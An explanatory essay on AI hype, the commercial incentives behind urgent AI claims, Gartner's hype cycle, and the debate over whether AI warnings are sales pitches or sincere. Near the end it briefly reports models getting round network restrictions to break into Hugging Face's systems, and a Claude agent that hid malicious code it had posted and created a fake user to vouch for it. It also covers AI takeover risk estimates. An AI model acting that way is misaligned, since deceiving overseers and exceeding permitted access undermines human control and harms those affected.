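# AI hype and the commercial incentives behind urgent claims on social media

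## What hype means and who gains from it

AI hype means claims about artificial intelligence that go beyond the evidence, together with the attention and money those claims attract. It has existed since the 1950s and increased greatly after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. On social media, company heads, investors, journalists and people who post for a living tell large audiences that AI is about to remake the economy or endanger the human race. Many of them gain money or influence when people believe these claims, whether or not the claims are true.

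Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, counts any description of an AI system as hype if neither reproducible experiments nor mathematical theory supports it. On that definition, whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence available when it is made, not on whether it later turns out to be true.

An urgent claim is a public statement that AI will soon change the world, for good or ill, and that people must therefore act now. Examples include an investor telling followers to buy before it is too late and a campaigner warning of extinction. An urgent claim is not hype if the evidence for it is good.

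People also use two other terms loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Scientists have no agreed definition of it, as Thais notes, so two forecasters can disagree about when it will arrive because one is thinking of passing exams and the other of doing whole jobs. Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It is judged by its effect on the economy and the way people live rather than by what the system can do, so AI may meet one definition years before the other. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

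### One claim taken apart

Early in 2026 Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, told the financier Laurence Fink that the world might have "AI that is smarter than any human" by the end of that year, and by the end of 2027 at the latest. Musk added that AI would be smarter than all of humanity put together by 2030 or 2031. In *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, Hendrix (2026) played a clip of these remarks to open a discussion with three people who study hype.

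Musk claims that a machine will outdo every person at whatever "smart" covers. Nobody can check that until somebody says which tasks count and which people the machine has to beat. He also gives a date, which could be wrong even if the capability arrives ten years after it.

The clip contains no claim about social effects, though listeners readily add one. Marché Arends, an investigative journalist in the same discussion, complained of the pervasive idea that AI will take everyone's jobs. For that to happen, AI would have to be capable of the work, employers would have to buy it, it would have to cost less than the staff, and the law would have to allow it. AI can be capable and still have little social effect. In 2024, when anyone with a phone could use a chatbot, only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, according to official figures reported in *Artificial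 intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, 2024). That figure is little evidence of what the models could do.

### Who gains

The labs have the most to gain. They need enormous sums to build their models, and Arends argues that investors supply the money partly because they fear missing a winner-take-all race. High expectations also attract skilled staff and customers. Thais gives two examples of firms that oversold to customers. The Chinese company Baidu cheated on a well-known image-recognition test and used the results in its marketing, and Amazon misrepresented how police could use its face-recognition software. Hype also brings political influence. Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a sociologist in Hendrix's discussion, argues that when Musk or OpenAI's head Sam Altman talks about AI's powers and dangers, he makes AI look inevitable, and governments come to think they must adapt to the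 industry.

Chipmakers sell to every lab. Nvidia, whose processors run most AI models, became the world's most valuable company in June 2024, as Haigh (2025) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, and firms in many other industries began to talk up their own AI spending. Early investors gain when later ones pay more. Linden and Fenn (2003), two analysts at the consultancy Gartner, advised in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* that venture capitalists do well to invest while excitement is rising and may want to sell some of their start-ups at its peak.

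Consultants can earn money from enthusiasm about AI and from the disappointment that follows. Gartner (2026) found that 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and that more than 60% expected to within two years. It also expected companies to cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. Planned deployments and the risk of cancellation both give companies a reason to hire an adviser. Academic researchers have a similar but weaker incentive. Private investment in AI was eighteen times as high in 2022 as in 2013, and Thais argues that funders who want quick results tempt scientists to exaggerate how fast and how new their work is.

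Newsrooms and people who are paid by the view on social platforms earn money from the claim itself. Jascha Bareis, a political scientist and another of Hendrix's guests, describes a journalist who repeats a big statement by Altman because it will bring clicks. Campaigners gain members, donations and a hearing from officials, and Arends says that activists use hype to mobilise people.

Professional sceptics also need to keep an audience. Their readers come to hear that the boom is hollow, so these writers depend on new booms to criticise. Some also fall into what the historian Lee Vinsel calls criti-hype, criticism that spreads a technology's inflated claims by warning about them. Others inflate figures of their own. Belsunces Gonçalves told Hendrix that almost half of American GDP in 2025 depended on AI or was related to it. That cannot be right for an economy of some 30 trillion dollars,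 and the figure was probably meant to be a share of GDP growth.

These gains come at different times. Someone paid by the view gets the money within days, whatever happens to AI afterwards, but a lab that has signed ten-year contracts for computing power is in serious trouble if its forecasts are wrong.

### Motive and truth

A commercial incentive to make an urgent claim does not make the claim false. Suppose the head of a chip company announces that demand for AI will double. The executive would say so if it were true, and might well say so if it were only half true, so the announcement is weak evidence that demand will double and no evidence that it will fall. Rejecting a statement because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy.

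A speaker's motive changes how much a statement tells a listener. Forecasters measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a statement is if it is true than if it is false. A strong motive moves the ratio towards one, at which point the statement carries no information. The ratio drops below one only in unusual cases, such as a start-up that boasts most when it is about to run out of money. The same reasoning gives extra weight to remarks that go against the speaker's interests, such as a lab admitting a failure or a sceptic conceding that a result is impressive.

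A speaker's financial stake is a reason to discount claims that rest on their word, but not a product that anyone can try or a proof that anyone can check. The stake doesn't show that the speaker is insincere, because the belief may have come first. Some people became convinced early that AI would matter, then took jobs in the labs or bought shares.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had an obvious commercial stake in self-driving cars when he said in 2017 that "we can realize this vision" right now. Thais treats the remark as hype, and Huang was wrong about the timing. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) recorded growing use of autonomous vehicles in some places, amid severe scepticism and the withdrawal of some operating licences. Huang's motive was the same for the date he got wrong as for the technology, which did arrive, though late.

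### Gartner's hype cycle

Many people in the industry judge such claims by a curve called the hype cycle instead of weighing each one. Jackie Fenn, an analyst at Gartner, drew the first hype cycle in 1995, and the company has published new ones every year since. Linden and Fenn credit Howard Fosdick, among others, with the earlier observation that hype comes before maturity. The technology writer David Gerard points out that Fosdick never presumed that technologies would follow the curve.

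The curve has five phases:

1. In the innovation trigger, a breakthrough, a demonstration or a press release sets off publicity, usually when only prototypes exist.
2. At the peak of inflated expectations, start-ups crowd in and the press is excited, though most companies have yet to act.
3. In the trough of disillusionment, early trials fail in public, coverage dries up, and suppliers merge or close.
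4. On the slope of enlightenment, better products appear and users learn what the technology is good for. Fewer than 5% of potential users have it at the start of this phase.
5. On the plateau of productivity, mainstream adoption takes off, at roughly 30% of the intended users.

The horizontal axis of Gartner's hype cycle is time, or maturity. The vertical axis was "visibility" in 2003, and Gartner now calls it "expectations." The change matters because people can talk constantly about something they no longer believe in.

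Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus rather than by formula, after talking to clients and suppliers and looking at press coverage. According to Linden and Fenn, the amount of hype counts for more than maturity in the early phases and for less in the later ones. Linden and Fenn gave most technologies five to eight years to cross the whole curve, fast ones two to four, and slow ones a decade or two. Gartner now puts the usual time at three to five years and concedes that some innovations "fall off along the way".

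The buyers are mainly organisations deciding when to adopt something new. Gartner sorts them into aggressive, moderate and conservative adopters, and reserves the research itself for paying clients. Sellers also use the chart, as the software company VMware did when it reproduced the 2024 AI version in a newsletter for its own AI product.

Generative AI, which produces text and images, was at the top of Gartner's hype cycle in 2023. 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment* quoted Gartner's judgment in June 2024 that it had passed the peak. Cloud AI services, which customers rent over the internet, moved backwards on the 2024 chart, although the cycle's five phases make no provision for that. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reported that they had fallen from the slope of enlightenment to the trough in a year.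 Gartner blamed problems with capacity, reliability and cost.

### Whether technologies follow the curve

Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies conform to the cycle because people are the constant in it. They also listed many exceptions. Text messaging skipped the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies, including AI, move repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment. "Ghosts" work but find too few users, and other technologies die out or shrink to a niche. With so many exceptions, almost any technology's history can be made to fit, so a fair test has to count how many technologies go through every stage of the cycle.

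Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, were the first to seriously scrutinize the hype cycle. They followed 46 technologies through Gartner's charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009. For three of them (tidal power, solar panels and a type of coal-gasification plant), they compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches, as outside measures of attention. They were strongly critical and urged Gartner to base the curve on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own data and reported "incongruences". Martin Steinert worked on both studies, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

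Later counts covered a range of industries. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, examined all seventeen of Gartner's emerging-technology charts from 2000 to 2016 and published the results as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation* quotes Mullany's conclusion that the median technology does not follow the cycle. Mullany argued that people believe otherwise because they remember that the technologies they use today were once oversold, but forget the ones that vanished.

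In 2024 The Economist extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten never came out. If both estimates apply to the same set, only about half of those technologies entered the trough. Railways and the internet fit the curve well. Cloud computing and social media rose without a bust, while excitement about home 3D printers faded and has not returned.

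These figures are rough. Mullany and The Economist both relied on Gartner's placements, which are matters of judgment, so they tested whether those placements follow Gartner's own curve. A technology can also leave the charts because it merged into something else or took a new name, which would inflate the failure rate. Only the work on energy technologies used an independent measure of hype, for three cases. Even so, the errors would have to be very large for the true share to be more than half rather than a fifth.

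The hype cycle is therefore a common story about technology but a poor description of how technologies usually develop. This matters because people in the AI industry use it as a forecast. In 2024, The Economist reported that technologists were citing the hype cycle to worried investors, as though the doubts were a stage to wait out before the recovery. By then, AI had been through several booms and at least two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell after promises went unmet, without reaching the cycle's plateau. By The Economist's count, a technology in the trough has about a four in ten chance of recovering, and its position in the cycle does not show whether it will.

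## The view that urgency is a way of selling AI

Technologists who tell worried investors that AI is just passing through a trough have something to sell. Some academics and left-wing writers think the same is true of the people who make most urgent claims about AI, including warnings that it could kill everyone. *The AI Con* (2025), by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, is the fullest statement of this view. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Hanna is a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. They call artificial intelligence "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets".

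### The sales argument

Investors can tell when a company fails to deliver a specific product, but AGI has no agreed specification, so it is much harder to show that a lab has missed its target. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call the term a "vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. Their example is Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, who said that "AGI is coming very, very soon" in January 2025, at the press conference where Donald Trump announced Stargate, a huge investment in computing for AI. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that nobody can properly test an undefined system for safety, whereas engineers can test one built for a stated purpose.

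Investors have put money into AI companies with little to sell. Bender and Hanna describe how the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two students auctioned their company in December 2012, when it had no product and its website showed only a name. Google won with a bid of $44 million. The sale is a weak example of hype, though, because the three had published a paper showing that their method, deep learning, worked, and most of today's AI builds on it.

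The argument also extends to governments, because if AGI is coming whatever anyone does, officials can only prepare for it. In *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, Widder and Hicks write that company leaders and venture capitalists presented generative AI as inevitable, with help from some media outlets. Hanna and Bender argue that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

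Others who hold this view suspect that the companies want regulation. Jones (2026) writes in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* that when labs ask for new laws, people begin to suspect regulatory capture, meaning rules whose costs hold back rivals. Both suspicions could be right about different companies. But if opposing regulation and asking for it both count as selling, a lab's position on regulation is no evidence of whether it is selling.

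Deadlines put pressure on buyers. Bender and Hanna define hype as the inflation of something that people "absolutely need to buy or invest in as early as possible" or else miss out. Managers fear that competitors will get ahead, teachers fear that pupils will leave unprepared, and students fear that employers will prefer someone else. Customers who believe that rivals will have a useful product within a year, rather than some day, have a reason to sign now instead of waiting and comparing prices.

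Warnings of extinction are harder to explain as advertising. In *The extinction pitch* (2026), the British writer Richard Seymour admits that they look like "a strange publicity gambit". The American magazine Jacobin ran the same essay as *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), with a summary explaining the warnings as insiders' way of saying that their work "is maximally important and demands unprecedented investment". Bender and Hanna likewise say that the warnings make AI's builders look powerful, even godlike. Seymour observes that such talk has not hurt the companies' valuations, which is a weaker claim than saying it raised them.

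Finally, these critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already harming. Bender and Hanna describe a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked attendees for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. They contrast this with two wrongful arrests in Detroit that followed false matches by face-recognition software. Police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters in 2020, and in 2023 they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) adds that exaggeration can do harm directly, by encouraging armies and hospitals to use systems that are not ready.

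### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi compared how much the groups worried about each kind of harm.

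Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. The headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of one danger leaves less for another.

The experiments are weaker evidence about institutions. A headline in a survey takes a few seconds to read, but a newspaper has limited space and a Senate committee has limited time, so one subject can crowd out another even if everybody remains worried about both. Bender and Hanna's main example is a meeting of this kind, though it supports them only partly, because Schumer said afterwards that AI posed "both immediate and long-term risks".

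### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 and defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel complained mainly about academics and journalists who gave companies free advertising by accepting their boasts and then describing the terrible world that would follow if the boasts were true.

Writers in 2026 have applied Vinsel's term to the industry's own staff. Seymour uses it for researchers at Anthropic who warned of extinction that September, and Jones defines it as hyperbolic self-criticism that promotes the power of technology. This changes the accusation, because the critics Vinsel described were credulous, while an insider who warns about a product may also profit from it. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, stay closer to the original meaning. They argue that protesters who attack "AI" as if it were a single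 thing support the story that it is a mighty threat, which tech leaders use to exaggerate what their products can do.

Seymour does not doubt that the Anthropic researchers believe what they say, but thinks they are mistaken about goals. Engineers train a language model by shrinking the gap between its predictions and the correct answers, and an observer can loosely call this the model's goal. People who fear extinction treat that goal as a real cause inside the machine that could produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Seymour argues that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat does.

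An incident in July 2026 is a problem for this argument. OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Seymour says that the models did as they were told and that "nothing went rogue". Leigh Phillips, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), says that they defied explicit instructions to stay off the web. But Seymour also says that the models worked out how to get round restrictions on their network access. A system that gets past a restriction because that helps with its task can be dangerous whether or not it has goals in any deeper sense.

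Phillips concedes that the charge of criti-hype seems reasonable after the failed promises of cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and after false alarms such as the Y2K computer bug. But Phillips points out that there was a wolf in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Past false alarms justify asking for better evidence this time, but they can't determine what that evidence will show.

### Shifting definitions of AGI

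OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". To show that a system meets this definition, someone would have to survey the work people are paid to do and find that the system does most of it better, with little supervision. Hanna and Bender compare this definition with the admission by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". They also compare it with a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, a major OpenAI investor, which defined AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit.

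A system could pass one of these tests and fail the other. One that was excellent at placing advertisements might earn $100 billion but be useless at most jobs, while one that did most jobs well might earn little because competitors offered the same thing at a low price. Hanna and Bender conclude that the definitions mostly serve the financial interests of the people who propose them.

Events in September 2026 gave people who hold this view more evidence. On 3 September OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, replied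 that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI, although Brockman personally thought "we're there".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been much less enthusiastic. A few days before the launch, he told a podcast that AGI was "a very poorly defined term" and "an irrelevant marketing term". These remarks are quoted from a personal blog post, *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), so their exact wording is less certain than Brockman's.

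Jensen Huang of Nvidia was the least guarded, declaring after the launch that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He also pointed out that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and that 400,000 more would soon be running. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026) noted that he had made the same announcement in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. On a call with investors in August, between the two announcements, he had dismissed the milestone as senseless and said that AGI already existed for certain tasks.

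None of the three was reporting a test of Astra against the charter. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, judged that the public evidence showed a major advance but did not show that Astra was better than people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI could not use the term "AGI" lightly while it had legal consequences under the contract, but by September Brockman could welcome everyone to the AGI era without committing the company to anything.

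This is the best evidence for the sales argument because it comes from the sellers' own words. It shows that a listener learns very little from the claim that "AGI has arrived." It doesn't show that Astra is weak, since anyone can test what a model does without deciding what to call it. Altman's remark also fits the argument poorly, because a company that planned to use the term "AGI" to sell a model would not usually have its chief executive disparage the term that same week.

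### Words with two meanings

"AGI" is so loose that it is hard to say what it excludes, whereas "reasoning" has a narrow technical meaning and a familiar everyday one. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) analyse words like "reasoning" in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Polysemy, where one word has several related meanings, is ordinary. It becomes strategic when a speaker benefits because different listeners hear different meanings, or because the speaker can later deny one of them. They coined the term "glosslighting" for one version of this, in which a speaker uses a word in its technical sense, lets the public hear the everyday one, and falls back on the technical sense when somebody objects.

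Their discussion of "reasoning" begins with a well-known paper by Jason Wei and colleagues on "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Wei and colleagues called writing these steps "reasoning". They left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'", yet their title says that the method "Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models". Developers of later models then reported improved "reasoning capabilities", by which they meant higher scores on standard tests. A customer may well take the phrase to mean that the machine thinks, although an engineer, if pressed, can reply that it refers to text the model writes.

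"Alignment" has the same double meaning. It suggests to the public and officials that a system shares human values. Engineers usually mean that they have trained the system on a stand-in for those values, such as a model of which answers people prefer. A company that promises only to train its system this way can therefore sound as if it is promising that the system will behave well.

LaCroix and colleagues do not require an intention to deceive, only that the misunderstanding is foreseeable and that institutions reward it. This makes the charge plausible, since most researchers who write "reasoning" are using their field's vocabulary, but it also makes the charge too easy to bring. Physicists gave "work" a technical meaning without being accused of hype. A better sign of hype is that a speaker uses the broad sense of a word to attract attention and the narrow sense to answer critics. Wei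 and colleagues came close to this by putting the caveat in the text and leaving it out of the title.

### Harmful because false, or harmful anyway

People who see urgency as a way of selling AI disagree about whether it matters that the claims are false. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) describe hype as stories that present AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary, and argue that it is a problem "not because it misdescribes AI" but because it entrenches the industry. By this they mean that power and resources collect in a few companies, AI spreads quickly through every sector, and the public has no say in where it goes. Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*. They worry that calling AI a bubble or a con "falls woefully short" when, as they see it, an AI jobs crisis is already under way.

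The disagreement affects what each side wants done. Luccioni and LaCroix recommend better AI literacy, which should help if hype works because people believe falsehoods. Chowdhary, Zhang and Green reject literacy as the remedy and want opponents to undermine the legitimacy of the people who promote AI and to organise against them.

No new laboratory result could refute this view, because a system that works can entrench a company at least as well as one that doesn't. For the same reason, the view is of no use to a forecaster, who could accept all of it and still expect transformative AI within two years. It also stretches the word "hype" to cover claims that the evidence fully supports.

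Bender and Hanna's position is easier to refute, because they say that the claims are false. They accept some uses of machine learning, such as spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists read scans. But they argue that sellers use the label "AI" to make people believe that machines can do things which "intrinsically require human judgment, perception, or creativity". They favour the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Bender, Gebru and two co-authors introduced in 2021. It describes a program that strings words together by statistical pattern without understanding them. In 2026, however, AI systems settled famous open problems in mathematics, with proofs that computers could check. The validity of such a proof doesn't depend on the reputation of the company that announces it, and the system cannot have copied the proof from its training data if nobody had found it before.

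They could answer that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check a proof, so a system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works, whereas nobody can check a diagnosis or a court judgment that way. This is a serious reply, and much of their case about hospitals and police forces would still hold, but they would have to give up the general claim that text prediction cannot do creative intellectual work. They could also keep "stochastic parrot" as a description of how the systems operate, but they could no longer use it to predict what the systems will be unable to do.

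Some on the left have changed their minds. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, complains that scepticism about AI has "warped" the judgment of otherwise hard-headed socialists. Villarreal agrees that there is an AI bubble and that nobody should take everything the labs say at face value, but still concludes that current methods are on track to produce AGI.

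## The view that the urgency is sincere and backed by results

People who think the urgency is justified point out that some of those making urgent claims about AI were making them before any company had much AI to sell. They add that researchers with little to gain are now among the most alarmed, and that in 2026 AI solved problems that specialists had expected to remain unsolved for much longer.

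### Beliefs that came before the money

The idea that machines might escape human control is almost as old as the computer. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, helped found an institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI, but soon decided that the dangers had to be addressed first. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote in a 2008 book chapter, adding that it could find another use for the atoms people are made of. In the same year, Shane Legg finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, which ends by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to "absolute power" and that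 people should prepare for it. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was "my number 1 risk for this century", and wrote on his blog that human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025, with an average estimate of 2028.

Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That May he told Elon Musk, in a private email that became public years later through a lawsuit, that he had been wondering whether anyone could "stop humanity from developing AI". He had concluded that almost certainly nobody could, and suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. They and several others launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and it did not sell a product until 2020.

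The private email is better evidence of sincerity than any public statement, because Altman had no customers or voters to impress. But "before the money" describes Yudkowsky and Legg's thesis better than OpenAI. Altman was then running Y Combinator, a start-up investment firm, and his email was already about beating a competitor. By late 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they needed a for-profit company to raise enough money. Yudkowsky had no stock to promote, although his institute relied on donations from people who shared his fears.

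These writings are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies invented talk of superintelligence to sell chatbots. They don't show that the talk is true, since people can sincerely believe something false for decades. They also show how little the story has changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, now describes a world "remarkably close" to the one he might have outlined in 2016, except for the timing. His picture of the danger predates recent events, which changed only his sense of how near it is.

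### Warnings from people outside the labs

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, hosted Christiano when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on three evenings in November 2026. Hinton told the audience that for most of his career he had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

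Christiano opened by telling the audience he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, and said that nothing else in his lectures mattered as much. He meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as a private citizen would have of stopping the US military. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

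Both men have closer ties to the industry than "outsider" suggests. Hinton worked at Google for a decade after it bought his start-up, and left in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Google pays many of its staff partly in shares, which they can keep when they leave. Hinton was also an early investor in Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists the lectures' main backers as an insurer, a telecoms company, a risk institute and the foundation itself, none of which is an AI lab.

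Christiano's ties are closer. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company and owns a large part of it. He sits on the foundation's safety committee and advises the US government on AI, though not on matters involving OpenAI. The foundation's announcement of his appointment did not mention whether he owns shares in the company. Field's article calls him "formerly of OpenAI" and leaves out the board seat, so its readers would think he is more independent than he is.

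His proposal would badly hurt OpenAI's business, though, by stopping its most valuable work, and that makes his warning more credible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks could take six to twelve months or so. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view. He does stand to gain in reputation, since he has spent his career on the problem.

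His estimates rose quickly that autumn. When he joined the board on 9 September, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over one year and 15% over three. On 16 November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The coin flip assumes that nobody slows down, whereas the September figures took every possibility into account, so the two are not directly comparable.

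Constantin reports that he changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Other people then changed their minds partly because he had. In *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says that he was already shortening his own forecasts, and that Christiano's interview added "further fuel". A person who counts alarmed experts may therefore be counting the same evidence several times, and much of that evidence is mathematics.

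### The results of 2026

On 20 May OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that, for points on a flat sheet, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements that break this limit. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The checking mattered because seven months earlier an OpenAI executive had credited a model with solving Erdős problems that people had already solved.

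In October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most computer scientists had assumed to be true. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2 to the power of *cn* steps in the worst case, for some fixed number *c* above zero. OpenAI's AI found a method that, for large enough *n*, needs fewer steps than this however small *c* is. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that a Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The new method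 may not be fast enough to be useful, and the more famous question of P versus NP is still open.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it limits how far the number of primes below any given point can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and volunteers spent the next day checking it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that they confirmed that the formal statement matched the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted it, so believing the result does not require trusting Anthropic.

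Few people had expected the proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recalls that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records had given only a 10% chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, seven famous math problems with million-dollar prizes.

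Together these results show that AI can produce new, correct arguments on questions that had stumped experts for decades, but they differ in how much the AI did by itself. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to a promising one and credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion. The Riemann result was therefore a joint achievement and is not evidence that Claude could have produced it alone.

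Commercial interests were present here too. Alpöge said he had discussed a constraint on the timing of his announcement with Anthropic's leadership. The constraint could affect when people heard about the proof but not whether it was correct.

### What the results leave open

The results provide little evidence about jobs. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities. Much office work is also harder to check than a proof, because it depends on knowing a particular firm and its customers, and its quality may not be clear for months. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

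A proof also doesn't show whether people can control the system that found it. Evidence about control has to come from how AI behaves when someone gets in its way. Christiano's main example in Toronto was a Claude agent that had posted malicious code on the software site GitHub during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. When a person got in its way, Field reports, the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code. This shows that a current model will sometimes deceive people to finish a task, but it falls far short of showing that one could hold out against a government.

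The hardest question is what the results imply about when superintelligence will arrive. Yudkowsky wrote after Alpöge's announcement that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams traces its symbolic importance in AI circles to *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI that sets out to settle the hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do so. But Bostrom used the problem as an example of a harmless-sounding goal, not as a test of how close danger was. When an AI did help to prove the hypothesis, it was still, by Patel's account, unable to take over most office jobs. Great mathematical ability turned out to be possible without the other abilities of a superintelligence, so it is a poor guide to when those will arrive.

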